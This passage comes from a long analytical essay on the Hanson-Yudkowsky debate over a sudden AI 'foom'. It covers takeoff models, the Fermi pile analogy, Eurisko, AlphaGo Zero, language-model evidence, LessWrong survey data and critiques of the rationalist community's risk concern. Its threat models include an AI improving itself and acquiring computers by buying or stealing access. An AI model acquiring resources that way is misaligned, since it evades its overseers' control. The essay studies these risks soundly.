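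The wolf example is fair, but it makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test. Hanson said he hoped there were other data to support Yudkowsky's ideas if Yudkowsky couldn't connect them to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that he needed only a rough answer, such as whether the curves fell within "the narrow range" that would permit a smooth takeoff. But someone has to measure or derive that range before calling it narrow.

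### Cascades and chain reactions

Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect sudden jumps:

- **Cascades** occur when one improvement makes the next possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing.
- **Cycles** occur when the output of a process feeds back into it.
- **Insight** is a single idea, such as calculus, that makes a whole class of problems cheaper to solve.
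- **Recursion** occurs when a mind improves the machinery it uses to make improvements.
- **Magic** was his name for whatever a smarter mind would discover that people can't foresee, as the Victorians foresaw flying machines but not nanotechnology.

The last of these is weak support for a fast takeoff, because there may be obstacles that people can't foresee either.

Yudkowsky illustrated cycles with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in December 1942. On average, each fission in their pile of uranium and graphite caused 1.0006 further fissions. The intensity doubled every two minutes and increased about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reaction run. If each fission had caused an average of 0.9994 further fissions instead, the intensity would have levelled off. Yudkowsky wanted to know the equivalent number for a self-improving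 AI, which is how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

A factor below one limits the total gain. His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and it uses the time saved to look for more improvements, the total rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent, and never exceeds 25 per cent.

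A factor above one keeps the process going but doesn't by itself produce an explosion. If every round takes the same time and the factor stays constant, growth is exponential, which is the k = 1 case of the simplest model of takeoff. Growth is faster than exponential only if the rounds get shorter or the factor rises.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why Lenat's Eurisko stopped improving itself. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. The program could change even its rules for changing rules, and it became champion of a space-battle game without having played a human before, but then its self-improvement stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the insight to search a large space of possible improvements effectively. Hanson preferred Lenat's own explanation, that the program knew too little. Both men accepted that Eurisko shows a program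 needs more than the ability to modify itself, but the case doesn't show whether the lack of insight or the lack of knowledge mattered more.

### The chimpanzee argument

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by Yudkowsky's figure, share 95 per cent of their genetic material, yet only humans build cities. In one post Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing about early humans before they had built any. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good as humans at trading ideas, so the two species will advance together. The believer answers that a small improvement in a brain might greatly increase what it can learn. Yudkowsky guessed that one change in humans had led to another, perhaps from modelling other minds to language and then to politics, and that this series never began among chimpanzees.

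Hanson accepted that humans had far surpassed chimpanzees, but he argued that this happened because chimpanzees could not copy useful changes in human brains, which spread only to human descendants. People can copy each other's inventions, and this has kept inventors' leads small. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs.

Yudkowsky said that a person couldn't install an improved part of an AI's mind, any more than a chimpanzee can borrow a human brain. That is true, but Hanson was asking about competing AIs, and whether their relation to the leading AI would be more like a chimpanzee's to a human or one company's to another.

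The example is good evidence that similar designs can differ greatly in ability. It is weak evidence about how much AI could improve within weeks, since humans took a very long time to get from their first improvements to cities. To estimate the size of the leader's advantage, Hanson and Yudkowsky needed to know how easily AI systems could share what they learned.

Yudkowsky had seen a great variety of designs at AI conferences and thought it would take immense work to get any two of them to exchange knowledge. He expected even two AIs with the same design to form their own concepts and so, in effect, think in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other technologies, which would make both knowledge and improvements easier to share.

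### A few insights or a mass of knowledge?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated face to face in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which has the same title as the book. By then they were arguing more directly about what intelligence consists of.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly a matter of design, and that good design came from a few deep insights. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two really important ones. If so, a small team might find the last one and have what they called "a brain in a box in a basement". He pointed out that humans outcompete animals that have been doing things for millions of years longer, because humans have a better mental design.

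Hanson thought an intelligent system was mostly a large stock of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He imagined giving some people somewhat better brains and leaving them in a forest. He expected everyone else to outcompete them, because everyone else would still have the culture humans had built up over a million years. After the debate he wrote that AI usually succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He expected future superintelligences to get their power mainly from their knowledge and computing resources.

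Hanson's forest example depends on the improvement being modest. An animal with a human brain would presumably still overtake chimpanzees eventually, and Hanson could accept that too. Knowledge and design are both necessary, so the practical question was how quickly a well-designed AI could acquire the knowledge it lacked. If it needed only a few months to read everything people had written, their long head start would give them little protection, even if Hanson was right that knowledge mattered most.

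### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Two years later, in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns an AI would get from investing its intelligence in larger, faster or better-designed minds. He described three possible answers.

In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement takes far more work than the last. In one version of the argument, the gain from thinking equals only the natural logarithm of the work put in, so a million units of work yield a gain of about 13.8. Adding that gain to the original million and starting again yields almost exactly the same gain, so reinvestment achieves practically nothing. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which millions of copies of a mathematician as able as John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

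In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the whole economy but no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI improves itself by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories, at least at first.

Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile again to show why delays matter. About 0.6 per cent of the pile's neutrons were released late. The reaction couldn't sustain itself without them, so it took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had produced a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. An AI that has to wait for new factories to improve itself could therefore grow much more slowly than one that needs only new code,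 even if each improvement leads to the same number of further improvements.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for good returns was human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to improve. The growth of the brain seems to support the same conclusion. In the 2008 dialogue, the believer argues that brains would not have kept growing if each increase had brought a much smaller advantage than the last.

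The sceptic in the dialogue reasonably replies that larger brains may have helped their owners attract mates. Evolution favours traits that lead to more offspring, whether or not they improve research ability. Some steps might also be easy for evolution but hard for engineers. And only a species that had evolved high intelligence could ask how difficult it was to evolve, so the human lineage may have been unusually lucky. Yudkowsky devoted sections of the report to the last two problems.

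Brain size was also a problem for Yudkowsky's wider view. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, which could suggest that computing power matters a great deal. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his reply that this "tells us very little" because the important differences were almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. He may have been right about brains, but he had no direct way to separate the effects of size from those of design.

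Yudkowsky's proposal in the report was more cautious than his arguments in the debate. He wanted people on every side to write down their assumed returns as curves and say which curves history had ruled out. Hanson had asked him for something like this in 2008. But the report left the main curve, the one for an AI improving itself, as an open problem.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and that the program had discarded all of it and played better as a result. By his account, it surpassed that knowledge in three days. He said the result looked nothing like Hanson's hypothesis and much more like his own.

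Hanson called the Go result a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools that progress quickly without much stored knowledge. This defence is reasonable, but he could use it to dismiss almost any result in a single field. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of it, conceding that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. If Hanson's side now thought the wider world was different because its facts were hard to learn, Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

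The rules of Go specify exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can learn from as many games as it has time to play against itself. It can't discover how a disease spreads or what customers want that way. Still, AlphaGo Zero showed that human knowledge can be unnecessary where a program can practice easily and results are clear. Those conditions also hold in some of mathematics and programming, a wider range than Hanson's word "narrow" might suggest.

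DeepMind later built a program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, and trained it first on human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this as slight evidence for Hanson.

### How do the two sides fare against language models?

Neither man predicted a system that would learn to write essays and computer programs by guessing the next word of a text, but some of their disagreements now have fairly clear answers. The post concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though it gives Yudkowsky two clear points. Hanson thought well of Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it was almost worthless as a route to AI. Language models have since made Cyc look obsolete. Hanson also thought copies of human brains were slightly more likely to come first than hand-coded AI, but such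 copies remain a distant prospect.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading systems use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An improvement to it by any company can help with speech and images as well as text. Sharing learned knowledge has also been easier than Yudkowsky expected. Developers can reuse parts of one network in another, and can sometimes combine two closely related networks by averaging their parameters. Neither method works for every pair of models, but developers can also train one model on another's answers.

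Yudkowsky was badly wrong about the role of computing power in AI progress. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could probably run a mind about as capable as a human's. Modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics processors to train a much larger image-recognition network than had been practical before. The computing power used in major training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. This is close to Hanson's picture of old methods running on cheaper hardware.

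Yudkowsky later said that researchers used so much computing power because of their own limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. Nobody can yet rule this out. If he is right, his being wrong about the last decade makes his fear more serious in one respect, because an AI that discovered a far more efficient method could immediately run it on the enormous data centres that now exist.

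It is harder to say who was right about knowledge. Developers train language models on a large part of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view that an AI would need humanity's accumulated knowledge. According to the 2023 post, Google's "PaLM 2 Technical Report" credited 18 people with work on data, more than it credited for the model's design. But the models absorbed this material in months using one fairly simple design, which counts against Hanson's idea that a newcomer would need a long time to acquire human knowledge.

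Yudkowsky has claimed the success of general models as a victory, saying that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specialized fields and that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. The post's author searched the book for an argument Yudkowsky remembered making, that humans can design cars without a Brain region specialized for it, but did not find it. Yudkowsky did predict that an AI with human ability in a field like biological research would be able to learn many other jobs, but he did not clearly predict that a simple design would be enough.

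The author also favours Hanson on how progress would come about, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. The transformer was a large insight, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but its publication let every competitor use it. The basement story requires one team to find something important and keep it to itself.

The post was later a candidate in LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, whose results came out in February 2025. One reviewer valued the exercise but thought the author had misread the current evidence in several places. Another compared both debaters to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions. The comparison is too harsh for the Cyc and computing questions, on which both men had taken definite positions, but it fits the argument over simple designs quite well.

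The record so far favours Hanson on their main question, whether one project could outgrow the world. Several companies sell general language models of similar ability. They keep the details of their best models secret, as Shulman expected a leader would, but sell access to those models, as Hanson expected. Rivals have repeatedly caught up, and all the companies depend on outside suppliers for chips and electricity.

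Yudkowsky can fairly reply that this describes AI development while people still do an essential part of the work, whereas his 2008 argument was about an AI that no longer needs them. Such an AI's methods might still reach rivals through leaks and common designs, or it might improve faster than rivals could copy it. Competition between human-run companies is evidence about how easily methods spread, but it doesn't show how long a lead would last once an AI was making most of the improvements.

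## Why did the concern take hold among rationalists?

Yudkowsky was already worried about runaway AI when he founded LessWrong, and the worry was always strongest among the people closest to him and his institute. Most readers came to the site for other reasons. In three surveys between 2011 and 2013, at most one reader in six named AI as the disaster most likely to kill nearly everyone this century.

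### From SL4 to LessWrong

According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was often frustrated that members of the SL4 list could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and mostly stopped posting to work on AI safety himself. When that work went more slowly than he had hoped, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required. He meant to keep teaching until a lasting culture existed that would let him return to research.

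Bayes' theorem is the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Yudkowsky's guide to it begins with a medical test. Suppose 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and the test gives a positive result for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer test positive, but so do about 950 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer, far lower than most people guess.

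In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former SL4 member claims to have prompted the guide by being so bad at basic Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote it in frustration. The memoir broadly agrees with the wiki. Its author remembers deciding first that the members were "all too stupid to help", and then that they were intelligent enough but didn't know how to think well. Years later, the author met rationalists in person in Berkeley and was surprised at how bad many of them were at rationality.

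Neither account is a good check on Yudkowsky's opinion of the list, because both come from inside the community he founded. The list's archives only partly support his opinion. Goertzel and Hibbard disagreed with him mainly about things nobody had measured, such as how quickly an AI could learn to rewrite itself. Bayes' theorem can't supply those numbers. If one person starts with a 1 per cent chance of a hard takeoff and another with 10 per cent, and both see evidence three times as likely if a hard takeoff is coming as if it isn't, they should move to about 3 per cent and 25 per cent. They still disagree, though both have applied the theorem correctly. Hanson knew the theorem as well as Yudkowsky did and shared a blog with him for more than two years, but Yudkowsky did not persuade him.

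The teaching did spread the concern, though. Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias, later known as the Sequences, covered probability, evolution, psychology and quantum physics as well as AI, so people who came for advice on reasoning also met the argument about AI. Many found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. It had brought in 196 of 1,090 survey respondents in 2011 and 400 of 1,636 in 2013. Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4, but they were soon a small minority. According to the site's own later history, activity peaked between 2011 and 2013.

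### Was AI a barred topic?

LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* records that Yudkowsky ruled out discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence on LessWrong for about two months, until the end of April 2009. Users joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", meaning the Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky had announced the pause on 9 February, explaining that Overcoming Bias had focused too much on the singularity and too little on rationality over the previous couple of months. His debate with Hanson took place during those months. The rule seems to have been part of Less Wrong's introduction from the start. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for the site, dates the post "About Less Wrong" to 23 February, and LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles* lists that post under the barred topic.

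Yudkowsky probably banned the subject of AI because he thought it would otherwise dominate discussion on the new site. He also had a practical reason for the ban, since his plan depended on people learning to reason well before they argued about AI. The ban could be read as a way to recruit people before telling them about AI, but it was public and had an end date, and the earlier posts on AI were still there to read.

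### What did ordinary readers fear?

The first survey of readers, taken soon after the ban expired, had 166 respondents. It seems to have asked which catastrophe they thought most serious, but the published *survey results* don't give the answers. It also asked whose version of the Singularity they preferred. Of the 114 people with an opinion, 85 chose Yudkowsky's and 29 chose Hanson's. Those 85 were a clear majority of that group but only about half of all respondents, and the results don't show how many of them were afraid.

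The later surveys asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. The 2011 figures below come from *2011 Survey Results*, and *2014 Survey Results* gives the size of the 2013 sample. The 2012 results leave out ten of the 1,195 responses.

| Survey | Respondents | Bioengineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI | Nuclear war | Environmental collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
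| 2011 | 1,090 | 194 (18%) | 180 (17%) | 151 (14%) | 145 (13%) |
| 2012 | 1,185 | 272 (23%) | 160 (14%) | 155 (13%) | 171 (14%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 374 (23%) | 233 (14%) | 210 (13%) | 251 (15%) |

AI came second in 2011 and third in the next two years. Natural and engineered pandemics were separate options, and about twice as many people chose one of them as chose AI in 2012 and 2013. People who worked with computers were hardly more worried about AI than the rest. In 2012, about 14 per cent of those who worked with computers named AI and 24 per cent named an engineered pandemic.

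Some readers found the 2011 survey result embarrassing for the Singularity Institute. More than a third of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, yet only 16.5 per cent of the whole sample named AI. One commenter wondered whether the institute had explained itself badly. Another said people would have called it groupthink if 83.5 per cent had named AI.

The question probably understates the worry, because it asked which disaster was most likely this century. Someone could think nuclear war twice as likely as a hostile AI and still fear the AI more, since survivors of a war might rebuild. In 2011, among people who gave a date for the Singularity, the median was 2080, and a quarter said 2150 or later. That quarter would have had little reason to choose AI as this century's most likely disaster, however dangerous they thought it was.

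Concern rose with involvement. One reader reanalysed the answers of 822 respondents to the 2011 survey, measuring their ties to the community by combining their karma (the points readers award each other), how much of the Sequences they had read, and how long they had been in the community. People with stronger ties were more likely to name AI, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely.

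Reading the arguments may have convinced people, or people who already found them convincing may have stayed and read more. A single survey can't separate these explanations. But people who were closely involved weren't more confident in every idea associated with the site. They gave lower odds than others that doctors would one day revive a person frozen after death. They were still more likely to have signed up to be frozen, perhaps because they were more willing to act on a small chance of success.

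Donations were even more concentrated than opinions. In 2012, respondents reported giving an average of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organization that taught reasoning skills. At least three quarters of them gave nothing, so a few large gifts accounted for nearly all of that average.

### A circle that chose its own members

Around 2010, LessWrong readers argued over whether a series of posts on AI was too dangerous to publish. One participant, who thought AI researchers should keep such work private, wrote that all the full-time employees and volunteers they knew at the Singularity Institute thought a hard takeoff much more likely than Hanson did, who put the probability below 1 per cent. At a workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, every attendee had wished that copies of human brains would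 arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. The participant attributed this mainly to fear of a hard takeoff, but admitted that the institute's employees and volunteers had probably chosen who attended.

That admission removes most of the unanimity's value as evidence. The commenter had also called Hanson extreme among skilled reasoners with no vested interest, a group that excluded people who had spent years becoming AI researchers. Others mentioned sceptical philosophers and economists, and cited a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The panel's members were on the whole sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The commenter replied that one should first check whether a philosopher or economist had learned the basics of AI. Someone then objected that this seemed to dismiss everyone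 except amateurs like the commenter.

Another participant explained how the institute's consensus might have formed. People who find a hard takeoff plausible are more likely to want to work there, and once there they hear more arguments for it than against it. But Katja Grace had been a visiting fellow there and still thought a hard takeoff very unlikely. The commenter who began the argument had twice applied to work with the institute and been turned down, and so had nothing to gain from its success.

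The people who joined this circle already shared unusual interests. Dai had started a mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist, and in *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told its subscribers that interest in such ideas seemed to go with interest in the Singularity. Of the three authors he had cited when he started the list, two were on the Singularity Institute's advisory board by 2010 and the third had spoken at its conference. Many of the institute's people had followed the list for years. Dai described LessWrong as effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky and warned newcomers to learn its standard material before getting into disagreements.

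Critics make a similar complaint about the professional field that grew out of this circle. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes a close-knit community that developed its own forums, forecasts and prize competitions, and got much of its money from donors who shared its outlook. The field's membership makes this easy to believe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports on a questionnaire sent in August 2020 to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The 135 were drawn from organizations including Yudkowsky's institute and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field.

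Even in this group, shared money and forums had not produced agreement on whether to fear a runaway takeoff or something else. Respondents to the questionnaire supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among several scenarios, one of which was a single superintelligence taking over. On average they considered the scenarios about equally likely, though individuals held strong and conflicting views. Around the same time, researchers in the field gave a median probability of 10 per cent that such a catastrophe would happen at all.

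Surveys of the wider field avoid some of this selection but have other problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a poll by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found. The group invited about 20,000 AI researchers, and half of those who answered put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk. If enough sceptics did the same, the poll would overstate how worried researchers were. But the respondents had published at the main AI conferences, and most had no connection with LessWrong, so the rationalists can't have been the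 only people who took the danger seriously.

This affects how much anyone should learn from the number of experts who expect a takeoff, but not whether one will happen. If fifty people join an institute because they find an argument convincing, their agreement adds very little to the argument itself. The same is true of agreement among sceptics who attend a conference because they find the whole subject silly.

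### Transhumanism and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the concern to older hopes of improving the human species. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) groups seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and aims, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

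The first part of this explanation is largely right about the rationalists. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Finney all went from the Extropians list to Overcoming Bias. The surveys also show a narrow group that cared a good deal about intelligence. In 2011, 89 per cent of respondents were male and 86 per cent were white. The surveys asked for IQ scores, and the average reported score was about 146 in 2009 and 140 in 2011. Men put the chance of someone now living reaching the age of 1,000 at 25 per cent, while women put it at 9 per cent.

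The connection with eugenics is looser. Huxley's transhumanism and the Extropians' shared a name and an ambition, but most Extropians were libertarians who hated the idea of a state controlling people's bodies. In 1998 Yudkowsky preferred AI to improved human brains because he thought it would be quicker, and his argument for a takeoff didn't rely on heredity. Good had published the argument in the 1960s, before there were Extropians. Someone who had never heard of either movement could arrive at the same worry from the idea that machines can design machines.

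Gebru and Torres's more important criticism is that the whole bundle treats intelligence as a single thing that one can measure and increase without limit. If that is a mistake, it affects whether the idea is true as well as its history, because a curve of rising intelligence means little if nobody can say what is rising. But the case for a takeoff does not require general intelligence. It requires AI systems to get better at the work of improving AI, and people can measure at least some of that work, such as writing programs that pass tests. The criticism is stronger against the further claim that an AI that excels at AI research would become just as good at politics, biology and war.

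The rationalists' transhumanist roots can explain why the idea attracted them. People who already hoped to live for centuries and leave their bodies behind had no trouble taking superhuman AI seriously. That background might have made them credulous, or it might have let them examine a real possibility that others thought too strange to discuss.

### An end of the world for atheists?

The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the concern with religious belief about the end of the world. In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), she drew on fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence. She found that some looked forward to a transformed life and others dreaded destruction, as people who believed the end was approaching have long done.

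This pattern is easy to see in the rationalists' history, in which a small group believes it has understood in time that a being far greater than people is coming soon and will either save or destroy them. Yudkowsky's account of discovering Vinge's book reads like a conversion story. Singler has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted by a LessWrong user in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. She compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. Some members saw the resemblance themselves, including one who, when asked in 2012 to describe LessWrong, wrote, "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter."

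Rationalists usually reply that they don't believe in anything supernatural. More than four fifths of respondents to the 2011 survey were atheists, and the median respondent gave God's existence a probability of zero. Singler can still say that people keep the shape of a belief after giving up its content. A better reply is that relatively few rationalists had a strong faith to replace. In the same survey, 297 respondents had grown up in committed religious families, 425 in families without religion, and most of the rest in lukewarm ones.

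The resemblance is also too broad to show much about whether the fear is justified. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change also involve a coming disaster and a small group that saw it first. Such warnings should be judged by whether they come with reasons an outsider can check. Hanson treated the claim about takeoff as an ordinary empirical claim and asked for growth rates and examples, which nobody can do with a revelation.

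Still, the comparison suggests a test, because believers in a coming end often move the date when the end doesn't arrive. Yudkowsky's early target dates were 2005 and 2010. They were more goals for his own project than prophecies, and when the project failed to meet them, he gave up the plan as well as the dates. The median date for the Singularity among LessWrong readers moved from 2067 in the 2009 survey to 2080 in the 2011 survey. The second survey had more than six times as many respondents, so most of the change could come from new people with different views rather than from readers postponing the date.

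### Becker and the appeal of salvation

In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker (2025) sees superintelligent AI, space colonies and immortality as promises of salvation through technology. He argues that these ideas appeal to the technology industry in particular because they reduce every human problem to an engineering problem, justify endless growth and profit, and offer an escape from all limits, including death.

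This is more convincing about the billionaires than about the early rationalists. In its first years the Singularity Institute had little money and nothing to sell, and its supporters gave up income to work on it. Many LessWrong readers had little to invest, since 43 per cent of the 2011 survey respondents were students. Wealthy donors did keep the institute going from its first year, so their motives help explain how the idea survived. But they were giving money away, and companies didn't earn large profits from general AI systems until much later.

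Becker's point about death fits the early writings better. In 2001 Yudkowsky counted each month of delay in lives lost. Ordinary readers wished for rescue less strongly, although they took the idea far more seriously than most people would. In a 2011 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that a person frozen that year would live again, and 47 people, or 4 per cent, had signed up to be frozen.

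Wishful thinking also explains the hope much better than the fear. Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to save everyone and for years resisted the conclusion that it might kill them. If the desire for salvation had controlled his beliefs, he would probably have kept the views he held in 1996. Becker could answer that believing in a danger only a few clever people can prevent is also flattering, since it makes those people the most important who have ever lived. That suspicion is fair for anyone who claims to be saving the world, and it is a good reason to check their arguments closely, but some people who make this claim are right about the danger.

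Becker also argues that the predictions are wrong, partly because no exponential trend continues forever. Moore's law, for example, has to stop before transistors become smaller than atoms. He is right that such limits exist, but as Muehlhauser pointed out, an intelligence explosion requires only that AI can vastly outperform people before reaching them.

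## How did the concern reach universities, funders and AI companies?

The concern spread through an annual conference, a few academic texts and a small number of wealthy donors, many of whom knew one another. Emails, court testimony and press reports connect it to the founding of three leading AI companies: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They show that several founders took the concern seriously, but it is much harder to tell whether the companies would have existed without it.

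### The Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and the Singularity Institute held it every year until 2012. The summit was open to speakers who did not share the institute's fears. The first programme included Drexler, More and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but also the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's Peter Norvig and Hanson spoke at later summits.

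Several people who became important to the field also spoke at the Summit: Chalmers in 2009; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, in 2010; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in 2011; and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, in 2012. Some were already interested, so their appearances don't show that the Summit changed their minds. For example, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, Legg's doctoral thesis on defining machine intelligence won him the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize.

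In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Chalmers and his critics

The Summit's influence on Chalmers is better documented. He wrote in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) that the invitation to speak there had spurred him to think further about the subject. He thought academics had neglected it, perhaps because it seemed so speculative. He set out Good's argument in a form they could challenge.

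Chalmers argued from three premises. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Second, AI more intelligent than any person will follow. Third, that AI will lead to superintelligence, which he described as as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise allows for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

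The third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the argument's most crucial assumption. He said it could fail if the gains shrank from one generation to the next, so that the total stayed small, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers.

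Chalmers then restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. His version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. This partly answers critics like Gebru and Torres, who object to treating intelligence as one measurable quantity. But anyone using this version has to show separately that each ability people care about rises with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers found this more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

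His claims about timing were cautious. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, though he thought "within years" could be reasonable for the last one. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a takeoff lasting several decades, and someone could accept it and still side with Hanson against a sudden local takeoff.

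The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published two issues of replies. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, a LessWrong post, lists Hanson, Goertzel, Broderick and the philosopher Daniel Dennett among the contributors to the first. Hanson argued that conflict between people and their more capable successors would resemble existing conflicts between generations. Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. In the second issue, Shanahan (2012) took up Wittgenstein's remark that people could not understand a talking lion, because they do not share its form of life. He suggested that an AI built by another AI would be much harder to understand.

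Some LessWrong readers were unimpressed by the first issue. One complained that Dennett had dismissed the Singularity without really saying why. Another, after reading the physicist Frank Tipler's contribution, wondered whether publishing in philosophy journals would help the Singularity Institute's reputation. Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second article with the same main title, *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012).

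The 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* also included both supporters and critics, with short replies to many of its chapters. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, argued that an intelligence explosion was plausible and that people should prepare for it. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that the Singularity could not happen, because growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Neither the journal nor the book contained a measurement of how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself.

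### Bostrom's account of takeoff

Bostrom, who had led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, gave the best-known version of the argument about speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate takeoff as lasting months or years, and a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

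His model of takeoff is a single ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. That effort can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the AI itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the AI begins to contribute more than everyone else.

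The crossover matters because improving the AI adds little to the total effort while people still supply most of it. Suppose people supply 99 units of effort and the AI supplies 1. Doubling the AI's contribution raises the total from 100 to 101, a gain of 1 per cent. If the AI also supplies 99 units, doubling its contribution raises the total from 198 to 297, a gain of 50 per cent. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Engelbart's team.

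After the crossover, the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If the AI does nearly all the work and recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially, which is the k = 1 case of the simplest model of takeoff. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to ability, k is 2 and growth is explosive. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of ability, k is 0.5 and growth is far slower.

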